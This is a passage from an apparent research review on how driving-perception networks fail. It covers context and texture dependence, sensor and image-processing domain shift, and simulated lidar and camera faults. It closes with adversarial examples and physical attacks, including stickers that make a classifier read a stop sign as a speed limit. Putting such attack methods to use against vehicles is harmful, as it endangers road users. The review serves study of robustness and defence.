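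More accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, which suggests that the weakness might fade as networks improve. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helped. Giving a network more photographs of the nine classes did not noticeably shrink the gap, and splitting the classes more finely shrank it by only 2.3 points.

Six years later, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) found the same weakness in 35 models, including CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, and vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. Older convolutional networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, slide small filters across the picture. The researchers erased the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole and inserted other objects at increasing "semantic distance" from the background's class. Accuracy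 was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest, and it tended to fall with distance in every model. These drops are not directly comparable with the earlier 6 to 14 points, because this test has 1,000 classes instead of nine and compares extremes instead of averages. They do show that larger models and training with text have not removed the problem.

The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, and the network treats classes with similar lists as alike. Bersch and colleagues therefore measured the distance between two classes as the angle between their lists, averaged over ten networks. This could be circular, because the distances come from networks whose errors they then predict, but accuracy declined in the same way with distances from independently trained networks. Distances from WordNet, a dictionary-like tree of word meanings, or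 from CLIP's representation of class names gave curves of a different shape. The orderly decline therefore depends on similarity as networks learn it from pictures. This matters for attribute lists because a person who ranked backgrounds by the meaning of their names would not have reproduced the decline.

On a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance, and these were more often human environments than natural ones. Natural scenes caused most of the interference, perhaps because they look more uniform. Streets are human environments, so the average decline in accuracy may overstate the problem there.

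### Roads, pavements and riders

Two older experiments on scenes closer to driving used semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, pavement, car and so on. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) tested a network trained on ADE20K, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, by removing one object at a time from the test pictures with a program that fills the gap plausibly. Removing the cars substantially changed how well the network marked out the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. In some pictures the network labelled pavement where there was none, although the road was unchanged except where the car had stood. It had apparently learned to tell roads from pavements partly by the presence of cars.

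The researchers then looked at unedited photographs with and without cars. The scores below are the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is perfect.

| Unedited photographs | Road | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 258 with cars | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 149 without cars | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| The same 149, after retraining on pictures with objects removed | 0.72 | 0.46 |

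Retraining recovered only part of the loss. Some of the gap may be unrelated to cars, since photographs without cars are more likely to show a footpath or a track with no clear edge. The removal test avoids this problem because it compares the same scene before and after the removal.

An empty road falls within any ODD that permits light traffic. The taxonomies list traffic density, so a developer could at least group test data by it, but one reading the entry "low traffic density" would not guess that it affects whether the car can detect the pavement.

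Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a method for finding which parts of an object's surroundings support the label a network gives it. The method blanks out everything except the object, then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original confidence. To check it, they trained networks on pictures that tied one digit to one background texture. By their measure, the method identified the half of the picture containing that texture more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

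They then applied it to 500 urban street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. When the network correctly labelled someone as a rider, bicycles made up 22% of the surroundings that supported the label. When it mislabelled a rider as a pedestrian, the bicycle share fell to 10% and the building share rose from 11% to 24%. For pedestrians, the bicycle share was 3% when the label was correct and 18% when the network mislabelled them as riders. In one image, the network labelled the head, shoulders and arms of a person with a pushchair as a rider and the rest of the body as a pedestrian. The support for "rider" came from the arms and the handles of the pushchair.

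The comparison between correct and wrong labels covers different people in different pictures, and the network probably did not label some riders as riders because something hid their bicycle. Even so, a network that treats a nearby bicycle as evidence for "rider" will have trouble with someone walking beside one. Elaine Herzberg was walking beside a bicycle in Tempe, but the published classifications do not show why her label changed.

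### Whether edited images mislead

A natural objection to this work is that its images are artificial. A cut-out dog has ragged edges and the wrong lighting, and a network might fail because of the edges, in which case the test would provide little evidence about the effect of backgrounds on the road.

The objection is right about comparisons that use only untouched photographs and random backgrounds. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs and 76.3% on random backgrounds. Its score on same-class backgrounds shows that about 14 of the 20 points lost come from the editing, or at least from swapping one suitable background for another. The remaining 6 come from changing the background's class.

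Researchers have also answered the objection in other ways. Bersch and colleagues measured how abruptly the picture changes at the inserted object's border in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. After they controlled for this and for the object's size and position, the decline with distance remained in all 35 models. Shetty and colleagues pointed out that removing an object affected only a few other classes, whereas flaws left by the filling program should have affected all classes. Their photographs without cars are stronger evidence because they were not edited.

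A driving simulator can render a scene with and without an object, which avoids the marks that pasting leaves at the object's edges. But simulated images differ from real camera images throughout.

These experiments establish which dependencies exist, but a network's error rate on random backgrounds does not measure how often a vehicle will meet a misleading one. Some of the laboratory pairings of object and background will never occur on any road. To estimate the risk, a developer needs to know how often people step off the pavement or roads stand empty, and for many dependencies nobody collects those figures.

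### Texture, shape and colour

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and image-recognition networks rely more on an object's shape or its texture. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the surface of another, producing, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The researchers made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, from source images that all four networks had classified correctly. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of those answers, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

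The training data caused much of this. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that surfaces no longer predicted the class, a ResNet-50 trained only on these images chose the shape in 81% of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard network. A network trained on both versions and then again on the originals was slightly more accurate than the standard one. Using it as the base for an object detector also raised the detection score on a standard benchmark from 70.7 to 75.1. Removing a shortcut therefore lowers accuracy in some cases but not all.

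This result became the standard account of what networks rely on, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the result. They instead weakened shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell in people and in networks. By this test, CNNs relied mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and modern training methods and architectures reduced that reliance considerably.

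The two findings may be more similar than their titles suggest. A patch of fur is full of small edges, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that a texture can contain local shapes, so a row of bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle does not. Both findings describe the older networks as relying more on small pieces than on the whole outline.

This weakness has shrunk. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025), which reviews earlier comparisons, reports that transformers make errors more like those of people and that the gap in robustness to distorted images is closing. For street scenes, *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) trained separate networks on single cues from Cityscapes and from CARLA, a driving simulator. A network that combined the shape and texture networks relied mainly on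 shape near the borders between objects. Results were similar for transformers and CNNs. The view that networks rely only on surface texture is thus a poor guide to current driving systems, but no taxonomy of roads and weather records an object's surface or local shape.

### Bodies, poses and clothing

Simulators let researchers replace one pedestrian with another while the street stays the same. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), each CARLA run used a single type of pedestrian and a single kind of weather. Detection worsened as fog thickened. Among pedestrians in similar clothes, gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on small bodies, which in CARLA means children. The experiments included no data on the same person in different clothes, so they did not settle how clothing affects detection in cases like the grey coat in front of the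 grey shutter.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several pedestrian detectors for driving missed people more often when their legs were together, when their arms hung straight or when they stood side-on to the camera. The pictures were not edited to change only the pose, so other differences between these people may contribute. A person standing with legs together is often waiting at a crossing, and a person who is crossing is side-on to the driver.

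Detectors also depend on which kinds of people the data contain. Common datasets put all pedestrians into one class. *PMMA* (2026) provides more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians, including users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and tests seven detectors on them. Such data can turn a hidden factor into a listed one, at least when somebody has thought of the category, which is easier for wheelchair users than for people standing with their legs together.

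Some developers now use vision-language models, which take images and text and respond in text, to interpret rare situations on the road. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested five models small enough to run in a vehicle, including one tuned for driving. They used the CARLA simulator to render sets of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or whether the pedestrian faced left or right, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activity. If the probe can distinguish the images, the layer carries the information in an easily usable form.

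The probe could easily detect a pedestrian's presence from the middle of the vision component onwards. No model explicitly represented the direction a pedestrian faced, though at short range the probe could sometimes recover it by treating the left and right halves of the image separately. Every concept, including presence, became harder to detect with distance. In some cases the probe found the information but the model still answered wrongly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and distinguish it from a perceptual failure, in which the information is never available in usable form.

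Tuning the models for driving did not fix their weakness in recognizing direction. The models were small, and larger ones may do better. The pictures were also easy, because the researchers avoided weather that hid the object and used night scenes only in a test with indicator lights. The direction a person faces is simple to name and important for predicting whether they will step into the road, but a description by road type, weather and traffic density omits it.

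Vision-language models can also guess answers from the wording of a question instead of using the image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five current models on questions from French driving theory tests. Adding glare, fog, blur or a partly covered lens changed their accuracy by little more than two percentage points, but accuracy was only 45 to 56% without these effects. Accuracy often fell more on questions about counting and locating objects.

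### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The properties discussed so far all have names, even if no ODD taxonomy lists them. The evidence that networks also use patterns without names comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these alterations exploit real regularities in the data. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the network, like bugs in a program.

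"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as useful if it correlates with the correct label. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, this means that the average of y·f(x) over images x is above zero. The feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst change δ to each image within a small allowed range, replacing f(x) with f(x + δ). Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

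The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a target class at random, say "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly, in whatever way makes the classifier answer "cat". To a person the picture still shows a dog.
4. Relabel the picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
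5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. Pictures of dogs, for example, have labels unrelated to dogs. A network that learned only from what people see should therefore do no better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. The network trained on this set scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

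The small alteration might add a trace of visible cat to the image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which the new label depends on the old one, so that every dog image, for instance, is relabelled "frog". A network that learned the visible shapes in these images would call real dogs frogs. The table gives the results for both versions and for a set of larger photographs from ImageNet.

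| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class shifted to a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the network was trained on altered pictures of dogs labelled as frogs, yet it often recognises real frogs. This is possible only if the alterations contained patterns also found in real photographs of frogs. These patterns are faint and invisible to people, but they predict the class well enough to account for much of a classifier's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

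Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling and got the same result, but found that it does not account for every adversarial example. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each altered picture also changed the copies' output. If it did, the alteration probably used a pattern in the data, because networks trained separately on the same photographs tend to learn the same patterns. Otherwise, it exploited a blind spot in the attacked network's own weights. A sizeable share of the weakest attacks exploited blind spots, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data. When the researchers built pictures to exploit blind spots, fooling one network but not its copies, ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct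 label in about 86% of cases.

A blind spot belongs to one version of the software and may disappear with the next update, so an ODD's list of conditions could hardly include it. A pattern in the data will probably be learned by every network trained on those data. Neither result measures how often these weaknesses cause errors in normal driving. An adversary searched for the alterations, and there is no reason to expect rain or dust to produce them, although attackers can exploit the same weaknesses on real roads.

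Larger training has not made it easier to name what networks respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared two transformers trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They split each model's internal activity into features and chose those that mattered most for its answers. The analysis used answers from 377 participants, who saw pictures that strongly activated a feature. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described it in words.

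On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for the features of the model of the same size trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for those of the foundation models. They also agreed less with one another about what the foundation models' features were. They were most confident about DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without labels, although they located its features worst and agreed least about them. An engineer who names a common cause after looking at a handful of failures may also be confident without being right.

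Most features were still fairly readable, and they were not harder to read in models that performed better on other tasks. DINOv3, whose training encourages features confined to a small part of the picture, scored almost 9 points higher on the clicking task than its predecessor. Training might therefore make it possible to name more of what networks use, which would help anyone trying to list it.

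## Changes of camera, lidar and image processing

The laboratory experiments changed a scene or edited its picture. A carmaker can change the picture while the scene stays the same, for example by buying a camera chip from another supplier. Researchers use the term domain shift for any difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. An ODD description lists some sources of domain shift, such as snow or darkness, but it would not change if a workshop replaced the windscreen of the car on the November side street.

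### From the street lamp to the pixel array

As light from the street lamps passes through the windscreen and lens, some of it scatters off dust, scratches and the glass surfaces onto the wrong parts of the image sensor. This lens flare can appear as coloured spots or as a pale veil that lowers contrast across the image, even around a person far from the lamp. A greasy film on the windscreen or a worn lens coating makes it worse. Sun glare, which features in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is analysing, is partly the same effect.

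Exposure software sets how long the camera's sensor collects light. At dusk it might choose 16 milliseconds. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, the image shifts by almost five pixels during that exposure, and a man in a grey coat may be only 21 pixels wide. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but makes him darker and the image noisier. A software update can change this trade-off overnight.

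Most camera chips read their rows one after another, which is called a rolling shutter. If the last row is read 20 milliseconds after the first, a van passing at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in between and appears to lean. LED lamps cause a different timing problem because many of them flicker faster than people can see. If a traffic light shines for 3 milliseconds out of every 10 and the camera exposes for 1 millisecond in bright daylight, the whole exposure falls in the dark phase in 60% of frames, and the traffic light looks switched off.

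Camera chips, with their colour filters, differ in pixel size, sensitivity to each wavelength and bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels they can record (256 for 8 bits, 1,024 for 10). Heat adds noise, since the stray charge in a typical chip doubles with every rise of six to eight degrees. An ODD description may give the air temperature, but a camera behind a sunlit windscreen can be far hotter than that.

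The image signal processor then processes the image in several steps, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate and information can be lost along the way. A noise filter cannot reliably distinguish the faint weave of a grey coat from random noise, so it may smooth away both. Sharpening can add a pale outline around a dark shape. If the system also compresses its images, it loses more fine detail.

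Gamma correction brightens dark areas by raising each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power below 1. If the man's coat measures 0.020 and the shutter behind it 0.025, storing them directly in 256 levels gives 5 and 6. An exponent of 0.45 gives 44 and 48, and an exponent of 0.3 gives 79 and 84. An engineer who changes the exponent to make pictures look better therefore also changes every number the network receives for this man.

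### One setting at a time

To measure how much such changes matter, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, first trained a car detector on 3,000 real photographs from one driving dataset and tested it on others. They used average precision (AP), which combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds and runs here from 0 to 100. A detector trained on KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe in Germany, scored 89.5 on KITTI images but only 25.4 on Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) and 35.3 on Cityscapes.

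That comparison cannot isolate the camera's effect, because the streets also differ. KITTI's labels also leave out cars less than 25 pixels high, so a detector trained on them learns to ignore small cars. The study therefore simulated about 4,000 city scenes, tracing light from surfaces through a lens to the image sensor, and changed one camera property while keeping the scenes the same. Repeated training runs differed by less than one point. The table shows some of the results and a comparison of road types on real BDD photographs.

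| Trained on | Tested on | AP | AP if trained on the test type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome chip | Colour chip | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Monochrome, 8 bits | Monochrome, 10 bits | 62.3 | 78.6 |
| Monochrome, 10 bits | Monochrome, 8 bits | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Colour, 16 bits | Colour, 10 bits | 69.4 | 79.0 |
| City streets (real) | Highways (real) | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| Highways (real) | City streets (real) | 67.1 | 69.5 |

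Changing the road type, which is among the first entries in any ODD taxonomy, lowered performance by about two points. Changing the bit depth, which no road description contains, lowered it by seven to sixteen. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different kinds of images, and some of the bit-depth loss may be a mismatch in numerical scale that rescaling would repair. Colour filters made almost no difference for cars, though Liu and colleagues warn that they might affect traffic lights differently.

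When training and test images used the same gamma exponent, the detectors did about equally well at every exponent. They transferred well between 0.2 and 0.3, but poorly when the exponents differed by more than 0.1. When the brightest part of the whole scene set the exposure, the detectors scored only 69 to 71 on the resulting images, regardless of which exposure method the training images had used, because the bright sky had left the cars too dark. Retraining can fix a mismatch in pixel values between training and test images, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

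### Skipping the image processor

Since so much depends on the processor's settings, some researchers train detectors on raw readings. *ILLRAW* (2026) argues for detecting objects directly on raw images because their values are proportional to the incoming light and keep the chip's full bit depth. The drawback is that raw images differ much more between cameras than processed ones, as Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *RAWild*. When they varied colour temperature, exposure and bit depth, detection accuracy fell sharply as soon as the images departed from the training conditions.

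The proposed remedy is a small network in front of the detector. It measures each image's brightness distribution, applies a smooth curve to the whole image and then corrects colours locally. On images from a 24-bit Sony chip, a detector with a ResNet-50 base scored 30.4 on plain raw data, 41.8 on the output of a standard image processor and 55.4 with the new adapter. With a stronger transformer base the scores were 32.5, 48.9 and 51.9, so the adapter's lead over standard processing shrank from almost 14 points to 3. On a low-light dataset, the adapter and standard processing scored almost the same with the transformer base, at 69.9 and 69.8.

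Plain raw input is therefore not a simple solution, though the evidence conflicts. *POS-ISP* (2026) found on the same low-light dataset that detection was worse after the camera's own processing than on the raw images, whereas *RAWild* found raw slightly worse with ResNet-50 and much worse with the transformer. Differences in the detectors and image preparation may explain the conflict. In *POS-ISP*, processing tuned for the detector generally gave better detection than the camera's own.

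One network can also learn from several cameras at once. On a collection of raw images with bit depths from 10 to 24, the *RAWild* adapter raised the score from 25.4 for plain raw input to 35.3. The cameras in the test images also appeared in training, so the result is weak evidence of how the adapter would perform on a sensor from a supplier the developer has never used. *RAWild* lists the scarcity of labelled raw images from many sensors as a limitation.

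### The laser pulse

When a lidar's infrared pulse hits an object that fills the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A coat that reflects 5% of the light therefore gives the same echo at 20 metres as a coat that reflects 20% at 40 metres. The two coats might look equally grey to a person, because fabrics can reflect infrared quite differently from visible light. The lidar reports no point if the echo is below a certain strength, and a firmware update can change that threshold.

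Retroreflective road signs send so much light back that it spills into neighbouring detector cells, and the sign appears in the point cloud with a halo around it. This effect, called blooming, can hide a person standing next to the sign. Reflections cause ghost returns. If a pulse hits a shop window 15 metres away, bounces to a pedestrian 8 metres from the glass and returns the same way, the lidar places a point 23 metres away, behind the window, where nobody is standing. Pulses from other lidars nearby can also produce false points, which is called crosstalk.

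The beam pattern determines how many points land on an object. The man in the grey coat received about twenty points from a lidar with rows 0.4 degrees apart, and would receive about ten from a cheaper model with rows 0.8 degrees apart. *MDT3D* (2023) reviews earlier evidence that 3D detectors depend strongly on the number of points per object.

The number of beams on a lidar's data sheet is a poor guide to detection accuracy. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a comparison of roadside lidars, found that an 80-beam configuration detected objects about as well as a 128-beam one, because the two have almost the same downward-pointing beams. Accuracy correlated better with the number of beams that reached the object. For CenterPoint, a common detector, the average overlap between predicted and true boxes was 0.18 percentage points higher for each additional beam on the object. The difference between 4.5 and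 67.5 beams on a nearby car therefore corresponds to about 11 points.

In the simulated comparison in *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023), detectors trained on sparse point clouds worked comparably well on dense ones, but detectors trained on dense point clouds did badly on sparse ones. A company that switches to a cheaper, sparser lidar should therefore expect more trouble than one that upgrades to a denser one.

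### Two fleets in the same region

Evidence from real hardware is scarcer because researchers must drive both sensor sets through similar streets and label the data by the same rules. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, did this at the Japanese company TIER IV, recording about 21,000 frames with a robotaxi and 13,000 with a robobus. The taxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam units around the body. The bus had 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, the rear and the front corners, because a single roof sensor on a large box-shaped vehicle would miss much of what is beside and behind it.

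A CenterPoint detector scored 53.1 on the bus's data when trained on the taxi's data, and 62.0 when trained on the bus's own data. Both datasets cover urban and suburban roads in the same region, so the different lidars probably account for most of the gap, although the taxi and the bus may not have driven the same streets. The loss varied by type of object, and the taxi-trained detector scored only 36.4 at detecting other buses, compared with 86.6 after training on both datasets.

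Retraining more than closed the gap. Training on both datasets raised the score on the bus's data to 64.5, and further training of some layers on that data alone raised it to 65.6. Part of the gain presumably comes from the larger amount of data. On the taxi's data, the same treatment raised the average score from 58.6 to 64.7 but lowered the pedestrian score from 67.6 to 65.0. Reporting only the average after a sensor change could therefore hide a drop in pedestrian detection that matters for safety.

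Retraining needs labelled data from the new sensor, which a company will not yet have when it chooses a supplier. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make networks less dependent on the beam pattern from the start. They merged many scans into a fuller model of the scene and trained the network to predict that model from a single scan. In certain setups, this improved results on unfamiliar lidars without any data from those lidars, which is promising but not a general solution.

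### Cars that were the wrong size

The best-known transfer experiment changed both the sensors and the country. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. A detection counted as correct if the volume shared by the predicted and true 3D boxes was more than 0.7 of the volume the two covered together. The detector trained on KITTI scored 12.3 on Waymo's data from the United States, where a detector trained on Waymo's data scored 67.9.

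Detectors trained on other datasets found the cars in KITTI but drew the wrong boxes, because they kept to the typical car size in their training data. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap requirement to 0.4 or less, these detectors performed on a par with KITTI's own. Wang and colleagues mention that Germany's best-selling car, the Volkswagen Golf, is about 4 metres long, while the bestseller in the United States, a Ford pickup, is about 5 metres. The most obvious explanation had been the lidar, since KITTI's car had one on the roof and Waymo's had five in all.

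A lidar normally sees a car from only one side, so the network has to estimate the hidden dimensions from its training data. If the predicted box is 25% too long and 10% too wide and too high, but otherwise in the right place, its overlap with the true box is 1/(1.25 × 1.1 × 1.1), or 0.66, and the car is counted as missed. Replacing the predicted sizes with the correct ones recovered most of the loss, and so did two remedies that a developer could use in practice.

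| | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Further training on data rescaled to the average local car size | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Further training on ten labelled local scenes | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| Correct sizes inserted into the predictions | 63.0 | 60.6 |
| Trained on the local data | 67.9 | 68.9 |

The original scores therefore overstate the danger, because a car with a slightly wrong box is much less of a problem than a car the software never finds. A box that is a metre too short can still matter when another vehicle pulls out just ahead. Once the researchers had identified car size as a hidden factor, it was easy to correct for, since registration data would supply the averages. ODD taxonomies list passenger cars but not their usual length in each country.

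Size was not the only factor. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore with a single 32-beam lidar, even a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 21.2. Waymo's data contain about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes. Distant cars in nuScenes have so few points that much of the information a detector needs is missing, and neither rescaling nor retraining can replace it.

### Where the cameras sit

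A camera is higher above the road on a van than on a small car. On flat ground, the point where an object touches the road appears y = f·h/z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, h the camera's height and z the distance. A network trained with the camera at height h₀ learns to infer distance from y, so at a new height h it estimates the distance as z·h₀/h. If the camera is raised from 1.5 to 1.8 metres, the network estimates that a person 30 metres away is 25 metres away.

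Real networks also use cues such as apparent size, but *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) identified depth as the main source of error when camera height changes. The distance that the network estimates directly and the distance computed from the ground plane err in opposite directions, so averaging them removes part of the error. On simulated data, averaging gave the best results to date but did not fully solve the problem.

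The loss can be severe in systems with several cameras. *CoIn3D* (2026) shows a standard multi-camera detector, BEVDepth, failing badly on an unfamiliar camera arrangement. It addresses this by reconstructing the training scenes in 3D and rendering them from other positions, including cameras one metre higher or lower. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) also converts whole datasets to a new camera setup, which reduced the loss for every detector it examined. Detectors that build a dense overhead map of the scene, such as BEVFormer, were the most robust to changed cameras. These methods spare a developer much new data collection, but they can reproduce only changes of geometry that the developer knows about, which excludes accidental ones such as a camera bracket bent in a car park.

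### Simulated faults

Many sensor changes are too rare or too dangerous to collect in quantity, so researchers add them to existing recordings. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 distortions, including noise, blur, compression and artificial snow, at five strengths each. A standard detector scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on average across the distortions. The size of a distortion did not predict the damage. Impulse noise had a drastic effect although it changes only a few scattered pixels, while fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but leave small structures intact.

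Adding repainted images to the training set, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classifiers, raised the average score on distorted images to 17.2, which recovers a fifth of the loss, and barely changed the score on clean images. The repainted images contained none of the 15 distortions, so the gain did not come from training on the distortions used in the test.

Michaelis and colleagues also used real weather to test a detector trained on clear-weather photographs from BDD. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. However, they remark that the images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road. A test plan could count rain as covered by this result even though the condition that impairs a camera was mostly missing from the images.

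*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on images with realistic haze and defocus, which were added using the depth information in stereo images. Some detectors failed catastrophically after changes that people could barely see. In the worst examples for one detector, moderate blur or haze lowered a person's score so much that continuing to detect that person would have meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. These are the most extreme images in the test, so they show how badly a detector can fail but not how often.

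*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) simulated 27 faults on public driving data and tested 24 detectors. The table gives nuScenes scores for three of them.

| Simulated fault | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Cameras only (BEVFormer) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
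| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Camera motion blur | – | 19.8 | 64.7 |
| Lidar crosstalk | 56.6 | – | 67.3 |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Error in the car's own motion estimate | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| One sensor's data delayed | – | – | 49.0 |

The simulated motion error degraded the lidar detector the most, far more than rain or fog did. A lidar takes time to complete each sweep, so software shifts the points to correct for the car's movement during the sweep. The simulated fault adds small random errors to the movement data used for this correction. A worn wheel sensor or a flawed localisation update could presumably cause such errors on a dry road at noon. Combining sensors helped greatly when only one of them was at fault.

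The choice of network also matters. On KITTI, simulated crosstalk lowered the score of the lidar detector SECOND from 81.6 to 80.2 and that of 3DSSD, another lidar detector, from 80.0 to 46.5. Any crosstalk limit in an ODD would therefore have to name the network it applies to. The data augmentation methods that Dong and colleagues tried, such as mixing parts of different training examples, hardly improved robustness.

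Simulated faults remain the standard test. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the same 27 faults, and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a similar set that includes missing beams and incomplete echoes. Dong and colleagues report that their simulated weather affected detectors consistently with real bad weather. Faults like crosstalk, which the benchmark simulates by adding strong random noise to a few points, are harder to compare with real data. Tests on stored images also leave out the rest of the car. According to *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), earlier work has shown that these tests do not adequately reveal failures of the whole driving system.

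The effect of misalignment between camera and lidar can depend heavily on the detector and the dataset. Dong and colleagues simulated a slight shift between the two sensors, as a bump in the road might cause. BEVFusion's score on nuScenes stayed at 68.4, while EPNet, another detector that combines both sensors, fell from 82.7 to 35.1 on KITTI. Misalignment is common enough in practice that the team behind ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

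## Physical attacks on signs, lanes, cameras and lidar

Worn lenses and misaligned sensors cause failures by accident, but security researchers cause them deliberately by putting stickers on a sign, projecting a picture onto the road or firing a laser at a lidar. Their work matters for ODD descriptions because it repeats the laboratory's paired comparison on real streets. A stop sign at a dry suburban junction at noon belongs to the same attribute cell with or without a few stickers on it. If a network reads it as "stop" without them and as "speed limit 45" with them, the cell contains inputs both inside and outside the competence region, and no value for rain, light or road type can separate them.

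A single pair like this refutes the strict claim that a network handles either every input in a cell or none. The weaker claim, that the error rate in a cell stays about the same in new places, may still hold if such inputs are rare in ordinary traffic. The experiments also range from testing one network on a prepared image to testing a complete car that brakes.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a pattern of black and white stickers, shaped to resemble graffiti, to make a classifier label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They optimised the pattern over many views of the sign so that the same stickers would work from different distances and angles. In photographs taken with a still camera at 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 metres) and angle, the classifier labelled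 the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then drove towards the sign from 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, filming with a smartphone, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled the sign without stickers correctly in every frame. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 80" in 87.5% of frames.

Neither network was part of a vehicle, and each only classified signs that the researchers had already cropped from the pictures. When the researchers cropped less carefully, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer less often, 70% and 60% of the time, but they still gave a wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time.

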